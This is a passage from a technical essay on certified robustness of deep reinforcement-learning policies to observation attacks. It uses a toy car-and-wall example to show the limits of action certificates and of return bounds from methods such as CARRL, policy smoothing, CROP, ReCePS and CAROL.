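where c is a small positive constant. The expression in square brackets is the lead that some other action has over a*(s) on a perturbed observation. If a*(s) stays ahead by at least c on every observation in B(s), the state contributes −c, the lowest value possible, and the penalty no longer affects the network's weights there. Neither the reward nor the environment appears in R.

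In the car example, a network that always chooses "go" crashes but has a lower penalty than policy B's two-unit network. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1 m, the action B's network chooses at 10, 8, 6 and 2 m leads by at least 2 on all possible readings, so each of these states contributes −0.5. At 4 m it chooses "go", but a reading of 3 m puts "stop" ahead by 2, so the state contributes +2 and the total is 0. A network that always gives "go" a value of 1 and "stop" a value of 0 contributes −0.5 at all five states, for a total of −2.5, the lowest possible. The whole difference comes from 4 m, where both actions are safe. Policy C's network has the same penalty as B's, because swapping the outputs leaves every term unchanged.

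Good actions have to come from the other part of the training objective, the ordinary Q-learning loss, which compares Q(s, a) with the reward the agent received plus the discounted value of the next state. The full objective adds R to this loss, multiplied by a weight κ. Suppose the car earns 1 for each move that doesn't hit the wall, 0 for stopping and −10 for a crash. After the car goes at 2 m and crashes, the always-go network's estimate of 1 is off by 11. Zhang and colleagues chose κ between 0.005 and 0.02, so in this example the network's advantage of 2.5 on the penalty counts for at most 0.05, far less than the loss from the crash.

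Training favours policy B only if the agent tried the fatal move during training and the reward counted the crash. If the car earned 1 for every move, including the last, with no penalty for crashing, policy A would collect 5 and policy B only 4. Both parts of the objective would then favour A, and training would tend to produce a fully certified agent that drives into the wall.

The order of training matters too. Zhang and colleagues trained without the penalty for the first 1.5 million steps, then raised ε gradually from 0 to 1/255 over the next four million. The network could learn something about which actions were good before the penalty took effect. If its choice at some state is still wrong by then, the penalty makes that choice harder to change, and only the Q-learning loss acts to correct it.

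Oikarinen and colleagues also add a loss based on bounds to the ordinary one, but they weight it by how much the actions differ in value. For each alternative action y, their loss for DQNs is

[Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)] × [highest Q(ŝ, y) − lowest Q(ŝ, a) + η]

where a is the action taken, the highest and lowest values are bounds over the perturbation set, η is half of the first bracket, and either bracket counts as 0 if it is negative. The idea is that switching between two equally good actions does no harm. For policy B at 4 m, both Q-values are 2, so the loss is 0 where SA-DQN's penalty was +2. This removes the charge for a harmless change, but the values are still the network's own. The always-go network has a loss of 0 at every distance here as well.

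Certified training can instead judge actions by the rewards in the agent's experience. For agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly, Oikarinen and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the ordinary loss under attack. In practice this raises the guaranteed minimum probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the maximum probability of those that turned out worse. In their paper on certifying safety, Wu and colleagues go further and treat total reward, a safety constraint and the size of the certified perturbation as three separate goals.

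### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

Researchers had already found that an image classifier can be too stable. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that deep networks are too sensitive to changes that don't matter for the task and too insensitive to many that do. On ImageNet and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they could alter the class-defining content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. They traced the problem partly to the standard training loss.

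A few months later, Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then tested an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test images, their automated attack searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to build a new image within the permitted distance of the original. They also made some images by hand. People then labelled the images, and an attack counted as successful if more than 70% of the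 labellers agreed on a new digit.

At a distance of 0.4, the automated attack changed the human label for 37% of the images and the handmade attack for 88%. The certified classifier agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images from the automated attack and on 12% of those from the handmade attack, the latter no better than chance. Its proofs were all correct, but a radius of 0.4 is large enough to turn some digits into others, and on those images a prediction that is proven to stay the same must be wrong.

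Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change to image x that gives it a different true label. If a classifier's prediction stays the same within a radius larger than ε*(x), it must misclassify some image near x. If the radius is smaller, larger changes that keep the true label the same may still fool the classifier. They prove that finding a measure of distance that avoids this dilemma for every image is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. They argue that training on extra, altered images may help with both kinds of error.

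The problem is slightly different for policies. An attack on the observation doesn't change the true state, so the right action stays the same however wrong the reading is. But a wrong reading in one state can be correct in another, as when a car 4 m from a wall gets the reading it should get at 2 m. If a proof shows that the car at 4 m goes on every reading within 2 m of the true distance, it also shows that the car goes when it is 2 m from the wall and reads the distance correctly.

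At 4 m, a certified radius of 2 m or more for "go" therefore proves that the policy is unsafe. At any distance d above 2 m, the same is true of a radius of d − 2 or more, so the limit at 10 m is 8 m. Policy B's radii at 10, 8, 6 and 4 m are 6, 4, 2 and 0 m, each 2 m below the limit. Policy A's unlimited radius exceeds the limit at every distance. A larger radius is better only while it stays below the limit, and finding the limit requires knowing which actions are safe in the neighbouring states.

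## What the certificate inherits from the clean policy

A certified radius can extend safety from a run with correct readings to runs with reading errors, but it cannot show which actions are safe. If a car drives safely on correct readings, and allowed reading errors provably never change its action along the way, those errors cannot make it crash. This is the best argument for invariance certificates, and under the right conditions it is a complete proof.

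### From a safe run to a safe run under attack

Suppose the environment is deterministic, so that taking action a in state s always leads to the same next state f(s, a). Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the states of the clean run. Let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be the states of a run from the same start in which an adversary perturbs every observation. Assume that at every state sₜ of the clean run, the policy takes the same action for all observations in B(sₜ). The two runs are then identical, by induction:

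- x₀ = s₀, because both runs start in the same state.
- If xₜ = sₜ, the perturbed observation lies in B(sₜ), so the agent takes the action π(sₜ). The environment responds to the true state, which is the same in both runs, so the next state is f(sₜ, π(sₜ)) = sₜ₊₁ in both.

If the clean run never enters an unsafe state, neither does the perturbed one. The rewards also match, so the return is unchanged.

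This argument also applies to policy D, which goes whenever the reading is above 2 m and makes no allowance for error. Suppose the car starts 9 m from the wall and readings can be wrong by up to 0.4 m. The car goes at 9, 7, 5 and 3 m and stops at 1 m. At 3 m the lowest possible reading is 2.6 m, so it still goes, and at 1 m the highest is 1.4 m, so it still stops. No reading error of up to 0.4 m can make it crash, however long the run lasts.

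The induction does not require the clean run to be safe. Policy A, which always goes, starts at 10 m and hits the wall on its fifth move, and the proof shows that it will do the same under every allowed perturbation, including any chosen to save the car.

The proof requires the whole input to lie in the perturbation set, including any past frames the agent uses. Deep Q-networks commonly choose an action from the last few frames, so an error in one frame stays in the input for several steps. In the ℓ∞ norm, the certified radius can stay the same, because four frames each off by at most ε per pixel are together still off by at most ε per pixel. In the ℓ2 norm, four frames each off by r can together be off by 2r, so the certified radius has to be twice as large.

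The proof also needs the action to stay exactly the same. With continuous actions, a small change in the steering angle leads to a slightly different state, where the clean run provides no certificate.

### Random transitions

Suppose the car's wheels slip on one move in ten, so that "go" covers 1 m instead of 2 m. Policy D is still safe on correct readings, because it goes only when it is more than 2 m away. A run from 9 m without a slip passes through the same states as before and has an action certification rate of 100%. But if the wheels slip on the first move, the car passes through 8, 6 and 4 m and reaches 2 m, where a reading of 2.4 m makes it go again. It then hits the wall unless the wheels slip a second time.

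A certificate for one run therefore does not cover other runs from the same start. The induction still works if both runs have the same random events, such as slips on the same moves. Since an observation attack cannot influence those events, this gives

chance that an attacked run is unsafe ≤ chance that a clean run is unsafe or visits a state where the action may change.

For policy D the right-hand side is about 30%, the share of clean runs that reach 2 m. The best attack succeeds in about 27% of runs, because the wheels slip on a tenth of the final moves and the car survives. Ruling out a crash altogether would require certifying the action at every state the clean policy could reach with nonzero probability, which is far more states than one run visits.

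### When one step is missing

The induction guarantees that policy B gets from 10 m to 4 m, where its action is uncertified. From there, someone has to check both continuations, which is easy for this car.

Checking every continuation quickly becomes impossible in longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues explain that with n uncertified states and m possible actions at each, finding the worst return means running all mⁿ combinations (their paper prints nᵐ). They certified 98.4% of their BankHeist agent's actions. At that rate, an episode of 1,000 steps would have 16 uncertified states, and with two possible actions at each there would be 65,536 runs to check. At the RoadRunner agent's rate of 47.5%, the number of runs would have 159 digits. Both counts are too low if the new runs reach further uncertified states.

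Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish step-wise from episodic certificates. They write that if the guarantee fails at a single step, the resulting certificate on total reward becomes vacuous or impractical to compute. In Pong, for example, a certificate that requires every action to stay the same can fail because of an action taken while the ball is far away, even though that action hardly affects the score. Their method certifies the total reward directly and allows individual actions to change.

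"Vacuous" is slightly too strong, because everything up to the first uncertified step is still proved. In a task where the danger comes early, those steps may be the ones that matter. But a rate of 98% is much weaker than a rate of 100%, because the proof may end after a few steps, whereas at 100% the clean run's result carries over in full.

### A bound that tolerates some change

Zhang and colleagues also have a theorem for policies whose actions can change a little. It applies to policies that choose their actions at random, and it measures change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. If the car goes with probability 90% on one reading and 85% on another, the distance is 0.05. Theorem 5 in their paper compares V(s), the clean policy's expected return from state s, with Ṽ(s), its expected return under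 the worst attack:

largest value of V(s) − Ṽ(s) over all s ≤ α × largest distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) over all s and all ŝ in B(s)

α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max

where R_max is the largest absolute reward for any single transition. The proof treats the attacked policy as simply another policy and uses a known limit on how far the returns of two similar policies can differ.

With γ = 0.99, the fraction in the brackets is 9,900 and α is 19,802 × R_max. The return of any policy lies between −100 and 100 times R_max, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 × R_max. The theorem is informative only if the distance is below 200/19,802, or about 1%. If rewards are never negative, the largest possible loss is half as big and the limit is about 0.5%. With a shorter horizon of γ = 0.9 and rewards of either sign, α is 182 × R_max, the largest possible loss is 20 × R_max, and the limit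 rises to about 11%.

The constant has to be large because small chances of a serious mistake add up. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step until it makes an irreversible mistake, and −1 from then on. It never makes the mistake on correct observations, but under attack it has a 1% chance of making it at each step. With γ = 0.99, its expected return falls from 100 to about −0.5, a drop of about half the largest possible loss.

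The published constant appears to be slightly too small. The 1 in the brackets stands for reward that the agent loses immediately by acting differently, but it can lose this reward at every step, so the term should be 1/(1 − γ). This makes the constant 2/(1 − γ)² × R_max, or 20,000 × R_max. In the example above, a 0.001% chance of the mistake per step causes a loss of 0.1998, just over the published bound of 0.1980. Either constant gives the same limit of about 1%.

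For a deterministic policy with a finite list of actions, the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. The bound is then either zero or 99 times the largest possible loss. It is zero only if the distance is 0 at every state, including those the agent never visits. In the car example, only "always go" and "always stop" qualify. For policy A, the theorem correctly shows that an attack adds no loss, since the car hits the wall either way.

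Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to justify their training penalty, not to issue numerical guarantees, so the size of the constant matters less. A smaller distance means a smaller worst-case loss, but that loss is measured relative to V(s), and the theorem puts no lower limit on V(s).

### The same bound for safety costs

Loss of return is also a poor measure of danger, because an attack can make an agent unsafe without lowering its return. If the car receives a reward of 1 for every move and no penalty for crashing, an attack that sends policy D into the wall from 10 m raises its return from 4 to 5.

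*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies this effect in tasks with a separate cost for entering unsafe states. A policy is feasible if its expected total cost, discounted like the return, is at most a threshold κ. The paper shows that any policy with a higher return than the best feasible policy has a cost that exceeds κ. An attack that raises the best feasible policy's return therefore also makes that policy unsafe, and an operator who monitors only the return would see nothing wrong.

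Their Theorem 3 is the counterpart of Theorem 5 for cost. If a feasible policy's action probabilities change at a rate of at most L as the observation moves, its expected cost under attack is at most

κ + 2LεC × [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²] × [p + γ/(1 − γ)]

where C is the largest cost of a single step and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. The product Lε limits how far apart the action probabilities can be, so it plays the part of the distance in Theorem 5. With γ = 0.99 and κ near 0, the bound reaches the largest possible total cost, 100 × C, when Lε is only about 0.25%.

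When Lε is 0, the bound is κ, the same threshold the clean policy must meet for the theorem to apply. The theorem does not cover a policy that exceeds κ on correct observations. Liu and colleagues prove that where the threshold forces the agent to give up some reward, the best policy (from a slightly larger class of policies) has an expected cost of exactly κ, so it has no margin even before an attack.

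### Evidence that the clean policy is safe

All these results assume that the clean policy is safe. In a small, fully known environment like the car's, one can prove this by checking every state. For most learned policies, the evidence comes from test episodes. If each episode independently has a probability p of ending in a crash, the probability of seeing no crash in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest crash rate compatible with n crash-free episodes at 95% confidence.

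| Test episodes without a crash | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Zhang and colleagues evaluated their Atari agents over 50 episodes. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes for each of their certificates on total reward, which hold at 95% confidence.

Clean tests and certificates together can bound the crash rate under attack. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 clean episodes in a simulator, and in all of them the agent was safe and provably no allowed attack could have changed its action at any step. By the induction argument, each of these episodes would have been safe under any allowed attack. The developer can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the worst allowed attack would cause a crash in fewer than 0.3% of new episodes. A thousand safe episodes under one particular attack would support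 the same figure for that attack only.

That conclusion is still statistical. The proof covers all perturbations in the set, but the 0.3% comes from sampling, and tighter bounds on the network cannot lower it. Applying that rate to new episodes assumes that they resemble the tested ones. A thousand drives on dry roads do not show how well the policy drives on icy roads. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day would have about 30 crashes a day, even without an attacker.

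Randomized smoothing adds sampling errors of its own. The radii that Wu and colleagues compute in *CROP* apply to the smoothed policy, so the clean tests have to use that policy too. With 1,000 episodes of 500 steps, 500,000 radii have to be correct at once, and each depends on two estimated averages. At 10,000 samples per state, spreading a total error probability of 5% over the million estimates raises the allowance for sampling error from 1.2% to 2.9% of the value range. The loss of accuracy is modest, but the certificates would take five billion evaluations of the network. Adding the 5% error probability of the clean tests brings the overall confidence to 90%, which doesn't account for the agent's own sampling errors in operation.

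### Would anyone deploy an unsafe policy?

A certified but dangerous policy is arguably only a theoretical worry, because nobody would use it. In their paper on certifying safety, Wu and colleagues likewise expect the unperturbed policy to work well in most cases, since otherwise "it would not even be deployed", and they regard attacks as very rare. They are therefore concerned with what happens to a good policy during an attack.

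The reply succeeds against policy A. The car hits the wall in every test drive, whatever distance it starts from, so nobody would put it on the road, even with certificates. Testing would also rule out the Pong agent with its "up" and "down" outputs swapped. These examples show what the proofs leave out, but they are not realistic accidents.

A policy that crashes on one trip in 2,000 is harder to dismiss, because it has a 61% chance of completing 1,000 test trips without a crash. The actions that cause its crashes may all have large certified radii, since a network can be consistently wrong in an unusual situation. The induction needs the particular run to be safe, and this requirement is not met on one trip in 2,000, even though the policy "works well in most cases."

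Choosing among several trained agents makes the problem worse. Training results vary so much that Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents with the same settings for some of their comparisons. Suppose a developer trains 20 agents, each of which crashes on one trip in 500, and gives each of them 1,000 test trips. Each agent has a 13.5% chance of finishing without a crash, and the chance that at least one does is about 94%. That agent then appears to have a failure rate below 0.3%, at 95% confidence, even though it is no better than the others. The developer would need to test it again on new trips.

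The reply also assumes that the decision to deploy is based on evidence about safety. A developer who compares agents by return may prefer an unsafe one if crashes do not affect the reward. A threshold on expected cost, like κ, allows some unsafe behaviour by design. If a high certification rate is one of the reasons for choosing an agent, the choice is not independent evidence that the clean policy is good. On Freeway, choosing by certification rate would have selected the lower-scoring agent.

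Wu and colleagues' algorithm first checks whether the clean run is safe, rather than assuming it, and reports a radius of 0 if it is not. The check takes only one simulated run and a test for unsafe states. An action certification rate includes no such check, so anyone who relies on that rate needs separate evidence that the clean policy is safe.

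## Certificates on return

A return certificate is a proved lower bound on the total reward an agent collects under any allowed perturbation. Unlike an action certification rate, it depends on the consequences of the actions, so a policy that reliably does the wrong thing should get a low bound. The bound may still be high, depending on where the values in the proof come from and whether the reward counts the outcomes that matter.

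### The car's worst return

Suppose the car earns 1 for every move, including a move that hits the wall, and loses 100 for a crash, which ends the episode. An episode lasts at most ten steps, and rewards are not discounted. The car starts 10 m from the wall, and each reading can be wrong by up to 1 m.

Policy A hits the wall on its fifth move, so its return is 5 − 100 = −95 whatever the adversary does. Policy B always reaches 4 m, where the adversary can keep the car by giving a low reading at each of the seven remaining steps, for a return of 3. If the adversary ever lets it move on, the car stops at 2 m and earns 4.

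| Policy | Actions provably unchanged | Return on correct readings | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | −95 | −95 |
| B | 90% | 4 | 3 |
| C | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 40% | 4 | −95 |

Policies A and C have higher certification rates than B, but B has the highest worst return. C never leaves 10 m and earns nothing. The worst return also differs between B and D, which drive identically when their readings are correct.

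These values come from following every possible run by hand. Larger tasks need a method that does not list every run, and the available methods differ in what they treat as the return.

### CARRL and the network's own Q-values

Everett and colleagues' rule, CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL), takes the action with the best worst-case Q-value. An earlier version appeared in Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. CARRL runs on top of a trained DQN. At every step, it uses bound propagation to find a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all true states within ε of the observed state.

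For example, an ordinary DQN using the two-unit network from the section on proving unchanged actions goes on a reading of 4.5 m, because Q(go) = 3 and Q(stop) = 2. With ε = 1 m, the true distance could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.5 m. Over that range Q(go) can be as low as 1, while Q(stop) never falls below 2, so CARRL stops. On this network, CARRL goes only on readings of 5 m or more, so its threshold is exactly ε higher than policy B's.

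CARRL also gives a certificate for each decision. If s is the true state, which the agent doesn't know, then

0 ≤ Q(s, best action in s) − Q(s, chosen action) ≤ (highest upper limit of any action) − (lower limit of the chosen action)

The true state lies somewhere in the set, so the best action's value cannot exceed the highest upper limit, and the chosen action's value cannot be below its own lower limit. In the example, the highest upper limit is Q(go) = 5 and the lower limit of "stop" is 2, so the value of stopping is at most 3 below that of the best action. The largest actual gap is 2.5, which occurs when the car's true distance is 5.5 m.

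Every Q in this formula is an output of the network. Policy C's network has the two outputs swapped. When Policy C's car reads 2 m, Q(go) is between 2 and 4 and Q(stop) is 0 for all true distances from 1 to 3 m. CARRL chooses "go" and certifies that this is at most 2 worse than the best action. With the rewards above and a true distance of 2 m, going is worth −99 and stopping is worth 0, so the real loss is 99.

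Everett and colleagues assume that training makes the network converge to the optimal Q-function. In their simplest correction for when it doesn't, they assume that the network's error is at most α and widen the limits by α on each side, which increases the certificate by 2α. Policy C's network is wrong by 102 about going at 2 m, so α would have to be at least 102 and the corrected certificate at least 206, which is true but useless. The correction would not change the car's behaviour either, since it lowers all the lower limits equally. In practice nobody knows α, and Everett and colleagues describe guaranteed convergence as a major open problem in deep learning. Kumar and colleagues make the same objection to the 2019 version, arguing that it guarantees only the stability of the network's approximate Q-value and not the true reward.

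Even with an exact Q-function, a certificate for one decision would not certify the return of a whole run. The optimal Q-value of an action assumes that the agent acts optimally from the next step on, but the adversary can interfere again at that step. With an exact Q-function, the return lost over a run equals the expected sum of the losses at each step, so ten steps that are each certified to lose at most 3 could lose 30 in total.

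### What CARRL did in tests

In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The robot moved at 1 m/s and chose among 11 heading changes. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, and 0 otherwise. Only the other agent's measured position was corrupted, either by noise or by an attack designed to make the robot take the action with the lowest Q-value.

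As the perturbations grew, the ordinary DQN collided more often and received less reward. CARRL reduced the collisions, and a larger safety parameter ε reduced them further. Reward rose with ε at first, but dropped sharply above about 0.2 because the robot became too cautious. At ε = 2 it ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

Lütjens and colleagues attribute this mostly to the Q-function. A large ε brings in states far from the training data, where the network's values are inaccurate. But they add that even with a perfect Q-function, the robot could flee or freeze if every action might lead to a collision from some state in the set.

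The second test was cartpole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 per step, up to 200.

| Perturbation of the observations | Ordinary DQN, undisturbed | Ordinary DQN, perturbed | CARRL, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack of size 0.075 (2020 version) | 200 | 105 | 200, with ε = 0.1 |
| Random noise of up to 0.25 (2019 version) | 199 | 141 | 180, with ε = 0.05 |

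Tighter bounds would have changed few of CARRL's decisions. In the collision task with ε below 0.1, a slower method that computes tighter bounds by linear programming chose the same action as CARRL more than 99% of the time. CARRL is also fast enough for a robot, taking about 1.9 milliseconds per decision compared with 0.3 for the plain network.

These results support choosing actions by their worst case, but they are scores measured in simulated episodes. The certificates bound a difference between Q-values at one step, and they don't guarantee any collision rate or episode score.

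### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues bound the reward the environment actually gives, without using the Q-function in the proof. Their policy smoothing adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before the agent acts on it. The agent receives only one noisy copy per step, so smoothing adds almost no computation.

The ℓ2 norm of all the adversary's perturbations over an episode, taken together, must not exceed a budget B. The adversary can divide this budget among frames as it likes, for example by perturbing only the few frames in which the ball is about to reach the paddle. It can also adapt to what the agent has done so far.

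Suppose the smoothed agent reaches some target, such as winning the game, with probability at least p when nobody interferes. Theorem 1 states that under any such attack,

chance of reaching the target ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the formula for CROP's radius.

| Chance without an attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
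| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.97% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 92% | 67% |

The last row is the best that 10,000 test episodes can support at 95% confidence, even if the agent wins them all.

The formula has the same form as the one for image classifiers, but the classifier's proof does not carry over. In a game, the agent's actions reveal something about the noise it received, and the adversary can use this to choose the next perturbation. The combined noise and perturbations then no longer follow a Gaussian with a shifted centre, as the classifier's proof requires. Kumar and colleagues first show that an adversary gains nothing by acting randomly. They then show that the worst case over all adversaries and all games is no worse than one in which the adversary uses its whole budget on a single number in the first observation. This reduces the problem to comparing two Gaussians whose centres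 are B apart, which gives the formula.

The method bounds the average reward by estimating the probability of exceeding each reward level, allowing for sampling error, applying the formula at every level and combining the results. The inputs are the total rewards of the sampled episodes, σ and B. The proof does not use the network's weights, a model of the environment, or the assumption that the next state depends only on the present one.

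The theorem is tight. The paper constructs a one-step game in which the attack lowers the probability by exactly the stated amount, so nobody could improve the formula without assuming more about the game.

### Where the bound runs out

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks, including cartpole and one round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps and gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In these two tasks, the proved lower bound on the smoothed agent's score was higher than the score undefended agents achieved under an attack. This is a strong result because the bound covers the worst possible case for the smoothed agent, while the undefended agents faced a single attack. An attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificates allow, but the researchers could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak.

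The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has scored 21 goals. The proof has to cover games in which a single perturbation affects all later rewards, but in real Pong each round starts almost afresh, so an adversary has to attack round after round. The budget needed for this grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

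The car has the same problem. Suppose policy B drives on readings with added noise of standard deviation 0.5 m. The noise alone makes it crash in about 0.016% of ten-step episodes, because it occasionally adds 2 m to a reading while the car waits at 2 m. For an adversary with a total budget of 1 m, B/σ is 2, and the theorem limits the crash rate to 5.5%. The best attack uses the whole budget on one reading at 2 m and raises the crash rate to a little over 2%.

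An adversary who can shift each of the ten readings by 1 m needs a budget of √10, or about 3.2 m. For that budget, the theorem guarantees only that the car avoids a crash in at least 0.3% of episodes. Under the worst such attack, the car actually avoids a crash in about 87% of episodes.

### Three bounds from CROP

CROP, by Wu and colleagues, gives three lower bounds on return. Two of them use global smoothing, which adds noise to every observation and treats the whole run as one function of the noise. The adversary can perturb each of H steps by up to ε, so the total perturbation is at most ε√H. Let z = ε√H/σ.

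The expectation bound limits the average return:

average return under attack ≥ average return without an attack − 0.80 × z × (J_max − J_min)

J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns, and 0.80 is √(2/π). With ten steps and ε = 0.1σ, z is 0.32 and the bound subtracts a quarter of the range of possible returns. The car's returns can run from −95 to 4, so the bound subtracts 25 points from a return that is at most 4. A heavy crash penalty lowers J_min, which loosens the bound for every policy, including those that never crash. Once z exceeds 1.25, the bound is below the lowest possible return.

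The percentile bound doesn't depend on the range of returns. Under attack, the p-th percentile of the return is at least as high as the percentile numbered Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − z) without an attack. In the same example, the median under attack is no lower than the 38th percentile of undisturbed runs. This bound depends on how often crashes happen, but not on the size of the crash penalty. It still weakens as runs get longer. Over 500 steps with the same ε and σ, the median under attack is guaranteed only to be at least the 1.3rd percentile of undisturbed runs. Wu and colleagues found the percentile bound much tighter than the expectation bound in their experiments.

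For the third bound, they return to the policy with averaged Q-values and search through all the runs an adversary could cause. Their formula for the certified radius extends to several actions. In the earlier example, where two actions have rescaled values of 0.8 and 0.6, the adversary needs a perturbation of at least 0.29σ to make the policy choose the second. If there is a third action with a value of 0.3, making the policy choose it takes at least 0.68σ. For a given ε, the formula therefore gives the actions that are possible in each state. The algorithm tries each of them in the simulator, repeats this in every state it reaches, and takes the lowest return it finds. The search needs a deterministic environment and a simulator that can go back to an earlier state.

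With exact radii, the search for policy B and ε = 1 m finds eight runs. In seven of them the car leaves 4 m at one of the seven remaining steps, and in the eighth it never leaves. The lowest return is 3. The algorithm then raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible, so its output is a list of bounds for different perturbation sizes:

| Reading error up to | Policy B | Policy D |
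|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 4 | 4 |
| any size above 0 but below 2 m | 3 | −95 |
| 2 m or more | −95 | −95 |

Wu and colleagues applied their certificates to agents from nine training methods. On Freeway, the search bound equalled the score under a real attack over a wide range of perturbation sizes, so in those cases the attack had found the worst run. On Pong, the search gave useful bounds only for small noise levels and small perturbations. Some agents with the same score under attack had very different certified returns, so neither number is a substitute for the other.

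### ReCePS and CAROL

All the smoothing bounds above measure perturbations in the ℓ2 norm. In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) wanted to cover other kinds of perturbation as well. They also object that the method of Wu and colleagues cannot handle an adversary that adapts to the agent. This objection applies to Wu and colleagues' global bounds but not to their search, which follows every action an adversary could cause at each step, whatever its strategy.

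ReCePS starts from the distribution of whole runs that the smoothed policy produces without interference, p. An attack changes it to another distribution, q, but only by a limited amount, which Mu and colleagues measure with an f-divergence. This is a family of formulas for how much two distributions differ, and the value is 0 if they are the same. The certificate is the lowest average return over every distribution within the limit ε_D:

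certified average return = lowest average of J over all q with D(q‖p) ≤ ε_D

There are infinitely many such distributions, but standard convex optimization can solve an equivalent form of the problem with only two unknown numbers. The algorithm plays some episodes to find these two numbers, then plays a larger set of episodes to compute a bound that holds with high probability. The other inputs are the perturbation size, the choice of divergence and σ.

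The approach covers perturbations measured by the ℓ1 norm (the sum of their absolute sizes) and, for the first time according to the paper, attacks that replace some of the agent's actions.

Mu and colleagues also report tighter bounds than earlier methods for ℓ2 perturbations, but there is little room for improvement over policy smoothing. A one-step game whose reward depends on a single noisy number can attain Theorem 1's limit at every reward level at once. Therefore, no method that uses only the returns without an attack can prove more than the exact formula does, and any gain must come from losing less to sampling error or to the division into reward levels. The guarantee also depends on the choice of divergence. For an agent that wins 99% of its games without an attack and an adversary with B = σ, Theorem 1 guarantees a 91% chance of winning, but limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence,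 a common member of the family, guarantees only 78%.

CAROL (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) computes a lower bound on the return without smoothing. It learns a model of the environment together with the policy and passes sets of states through both, step by step, much as bound propagation passes a set of observations through a network. It adds up the lowest possible reward at each step to get the bound, which also guides training. The method works with continuous states and actions.

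Its bound can be too low because of how the sets are stored. In the car example, policy B may be at 2 m or 4 m after four steps. If the method stores this as the interval from 2 to 4 m, it loses the fact that the car goes only when it is at least 3 m away. Subtracting a possible move of 2 m then gives an interval from 0 to 4 m, which includes a crash that cannot happen. The bound can also be too high because of an error in the model. Suppose "go" moves the car 2 m in the learned model but 6 m on the real, icy road. The bound of 3 is correct for the model, but the real car goes from 10 m to 4 m, goes again on a correct reading and crashes, for a return of −98.

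| Method | Needs | Proves | Holds if |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARRL | network weights, reading, ε | the chosen action's Q-value is close to the best one | the Q-function is right |
| Policy smoothing | sampled returns, σ, budget B | lower bound on the average return, or on the chance of reaching a target | test episodes are representative; total perturbation is at most B |
| CROP, global | sampled returns, σ, ε, number of steps | lower bound on the average or a percentile | the same, and the adversary does not adapt |
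| CROP, search | Q-network, σ, a simulator | lowest return of any run | the environment is deterministic |
| ReCePS | sampled returns, σ, a divergence | lower bound on the average return | test episodes are representative; attack stays within the divergence limit |
| CAROL | policy, learned model, ε | lower bound on the return | the model is accurate |

Only CARRL could certify policy C's move into the wall as a good action. The other methods use rewards from the environment or from a model of it, so the crash would count against the policy.

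### The reward decides what counts as good

Without the crash penalty, training favours policy A, which also has the highest certified return at 5, compared with 4 for D, 3 for B and 0 for C. All four bounds are correct, but the two highest belong to A and D, the policies that can drive into the wall.

A small penalty does not fix this. A crash takes five moves from 10 m, so a crashing policy earns 5 minus the penalty. B's worst return is 3, so any penalty below 2 leaves A ahead of B. The calculations are the same whether the penalty is 1 or 100, and a reader cannot tell from the bound that the reward is wrong.

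The rewards in the CARRL collision task show that this can happen in published work. A robot that reaches its goal in one attempt out of five and collides in the other four earns an average of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0, the same as a robot that stands still. A robot that succeeds slightly more often scores higher than the stationary one, which never collides. These rewards would be a poor standard for a certificate, though they may well have been sensible for training, because a heavy collision penalty can teach a robot not to move at all.

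A return certificate is still better than a certificate that the action is unchanged, because people can read the reward and object to it. In the car example, anyone who reads the list of rewards will notice that crashing carries no penalty. An action certification rate of 100% gives them nothing similar to inspect.

### What an average hides

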